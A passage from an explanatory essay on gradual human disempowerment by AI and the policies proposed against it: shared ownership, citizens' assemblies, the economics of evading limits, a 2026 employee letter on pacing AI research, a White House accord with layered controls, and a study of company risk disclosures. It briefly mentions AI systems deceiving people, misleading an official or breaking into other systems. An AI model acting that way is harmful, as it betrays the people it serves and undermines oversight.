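Shared ownership could give people an income that doesn't depend on a yearly budget. Alaska has invested part of its oil wealth in a public fund and has paid residents a dividend since 1982, but in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap. Giving each person shares directly would make such cuts harder, but then people could sell them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A ban on selling AI shares would prevent that, but it would also stop families from using that wealth in an emergency.

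### Voters who can act in time

Kulveit and colleagues list faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes among the measures to strengthen human influence. These would help voters act before they lose their bargaining power, whereas ordinary legislation may be too slow.

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations, are the best-tested way to make decisions more representative. Ireland's assembly began meeting in October 2016 and considered the country's ban on abortion, which voters repealed in May 2018. The German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. These examples show that ordinary people can deal with difficult questions, but the Irish process was slow, taking 19 months from first meeting to referendum. A government can also ignore an assembly's advice, or influence that advice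 by choosing the question and the experts.

Kulveit and colleagues mention several tools that might help with speed. AI delegates could argue for people's interests in more places than people could attend themselves. Conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if a law passes, might give voters early warning of a policy's effects. They also list a requirement that AI systems or their output be easy for people to understand, so that citizens can still follow the law and public decisions without a machine to interpret them. This could mean rejecting a system that makes better decisions but can't explain them.

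Giving voters more influence does not guarantee results they will later be glad of. Kulveit and colleagues are unsure whether direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run. They also say nobody yet has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept meaningful influence.

### Why limits wear away

Most of these measures sacrifice something, such as speed, money or better predictions. The more a limit sacrifices, the more somebody gains by evading it. Suppose a company saves $40 million a year by letting AI make decisions that the law reserves for people, and inspectors catch one such company in ten each year. A fine must exceed $400 million to deter the company. If better AI doubles the saving, the fine must exceed $800 million. The penalty for the planner that misled an official had to grow for the same reason.

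Governments face a similar temptation. If two countries start with equal economies, but one keeps people in charge and grows by 2% a year while the other automates freely and grows by 5%, the first country's economy will be only 56% as large as the second's after 20 years. Its citizens will be almost 50% richer than before and still have a say, but their government may be unable to match the other country's army or resist its economic pressure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might end up in the states where people have the least influence.

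They conclude that limits on AI influence will probably serve mostly as "stopgaps", though perhaps important ones on the way to something better. This is a serious objection to relying on any of the measures above for decades. It applies most strongly to rules that keep people in jobs where they add nothing, because the cost of those rules grows as AI improves.

The objection is weaker where a limit also prevents losses. A reviewer who catches expensive mistakes may save more than her salary, and an organisation that can work without its AI system can keep going if the system breaks down. A large market can also impose its rules on foreign companies that want to sell there. Some limits have lasted a very long time despite their cost. Rich countries ban child labour, for example, although some competitors tolerate it. But human oversight of AI is harder to enforce, because an inspector can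 see a child working in a factory but can't easily tell whether a manager thinks about the decisions he approves.

### Trying to slow down together

If anyone who holds back falls behind, the natural remedy is for everyone to hold back at once. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers believed that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that development could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the text and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

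The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not demand a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) describes the need for a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

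Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the timing of a slowdown matters. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. A company that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. If inspectors could expose a company that broke an agreement to slow down, and a penalty cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, both would do better by keeping the agreement. But a company that slowed down before its rival had agreed would still get only 1.

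In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This commitment is useful because outsiders cannot verify a slowdown without access, but it is also the step a company can take alone with the least risk of falling behind.

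On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

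- controls on models during training and use, covering cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- a company team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company fixes what the auditors find

The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". It might still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If companies follow it, the accord could help catch a model that breaks into other systems or deceives people during a task. But it sets no limit on speed, and none of the four layers concerns how many decisions people hand over to AI.

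In September the United States and China also agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should also help the two sides share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

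Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* also cites the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi wanted both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. A channel for discussing incidents could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but neither country could use it to check whether the other had slowed its research. Bessent also said in the interview that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

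### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would give China an advantage. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against the letter, which calls for international tools because no company or country can safely act by itself. Fortune reports that some experts want an arrangement like nuclear arms control. However, the signatories acknowledge that the tools for it do not exist, so anyone who doubts that China would accept inspections, or that inspectors could detect cheating, has good reason to doubt the plan.

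Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* includes another argument: people learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems, so a pause would leave them less prepared. This is a strong argument against stopping all research. Defensive work could continue if development slowed, though researchers can't practise on capabilities that nobody has built.

Delay also hurts people who would benefit from AI sooner. Trump has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which he considers almost completely good. Baker Botts reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that AI companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. If he is right, a badly designed slowdown could concentrate power in a few companies.

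Opinions in Washington vary. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari then called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

Slowing the most advanced research does not stop companies from replacing people with the AI they already have, so gradual disempowerment could continue. The delay helps only if governments use it to introduce measures such as oversight duties, shared ownership or reversibility checks.

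### What the largest companies acknowledge

Companies would have to carry out many of these measures, but few publicly recognise the problem. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They looked for any statement that recognised one of the 24 risks from their expert survey, whether or not the company described a response.

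Only four of the largest 100 companies acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. All four were in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and web search. None of the 100 smaller companies mentioned it, so the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 0.4%, though the true figure could be as high as about 3%. Among those of the largest 100 in sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to this risk, only 10% acknowledged it. No company in the study acknowledged that AI might concentrate power in a few hands.

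Saeri and colleagues studied company documents from early 2026 and found that 71 of the largest 100 companies reported some measure against AI risks. The companies seldom said which risk a measure addressed, so nobody can tell how many are trying to preserve human agency. The documents may also differ from practice, since a company can protect its staff's judgement without writing about it, or write about it and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied. The study leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they had no publicly traded shares.

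Under one proposal, all large companies would report on a few common risks, and on others according to their industry and their role in developing or using AI. Reporting costs little, so companies would have less reason to evade it than a ban on automation. It can also change behaviour. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. But lost agency, unlike emissions, has no agreed measure, so a company could meet a similar requirement with a general statement of concern.
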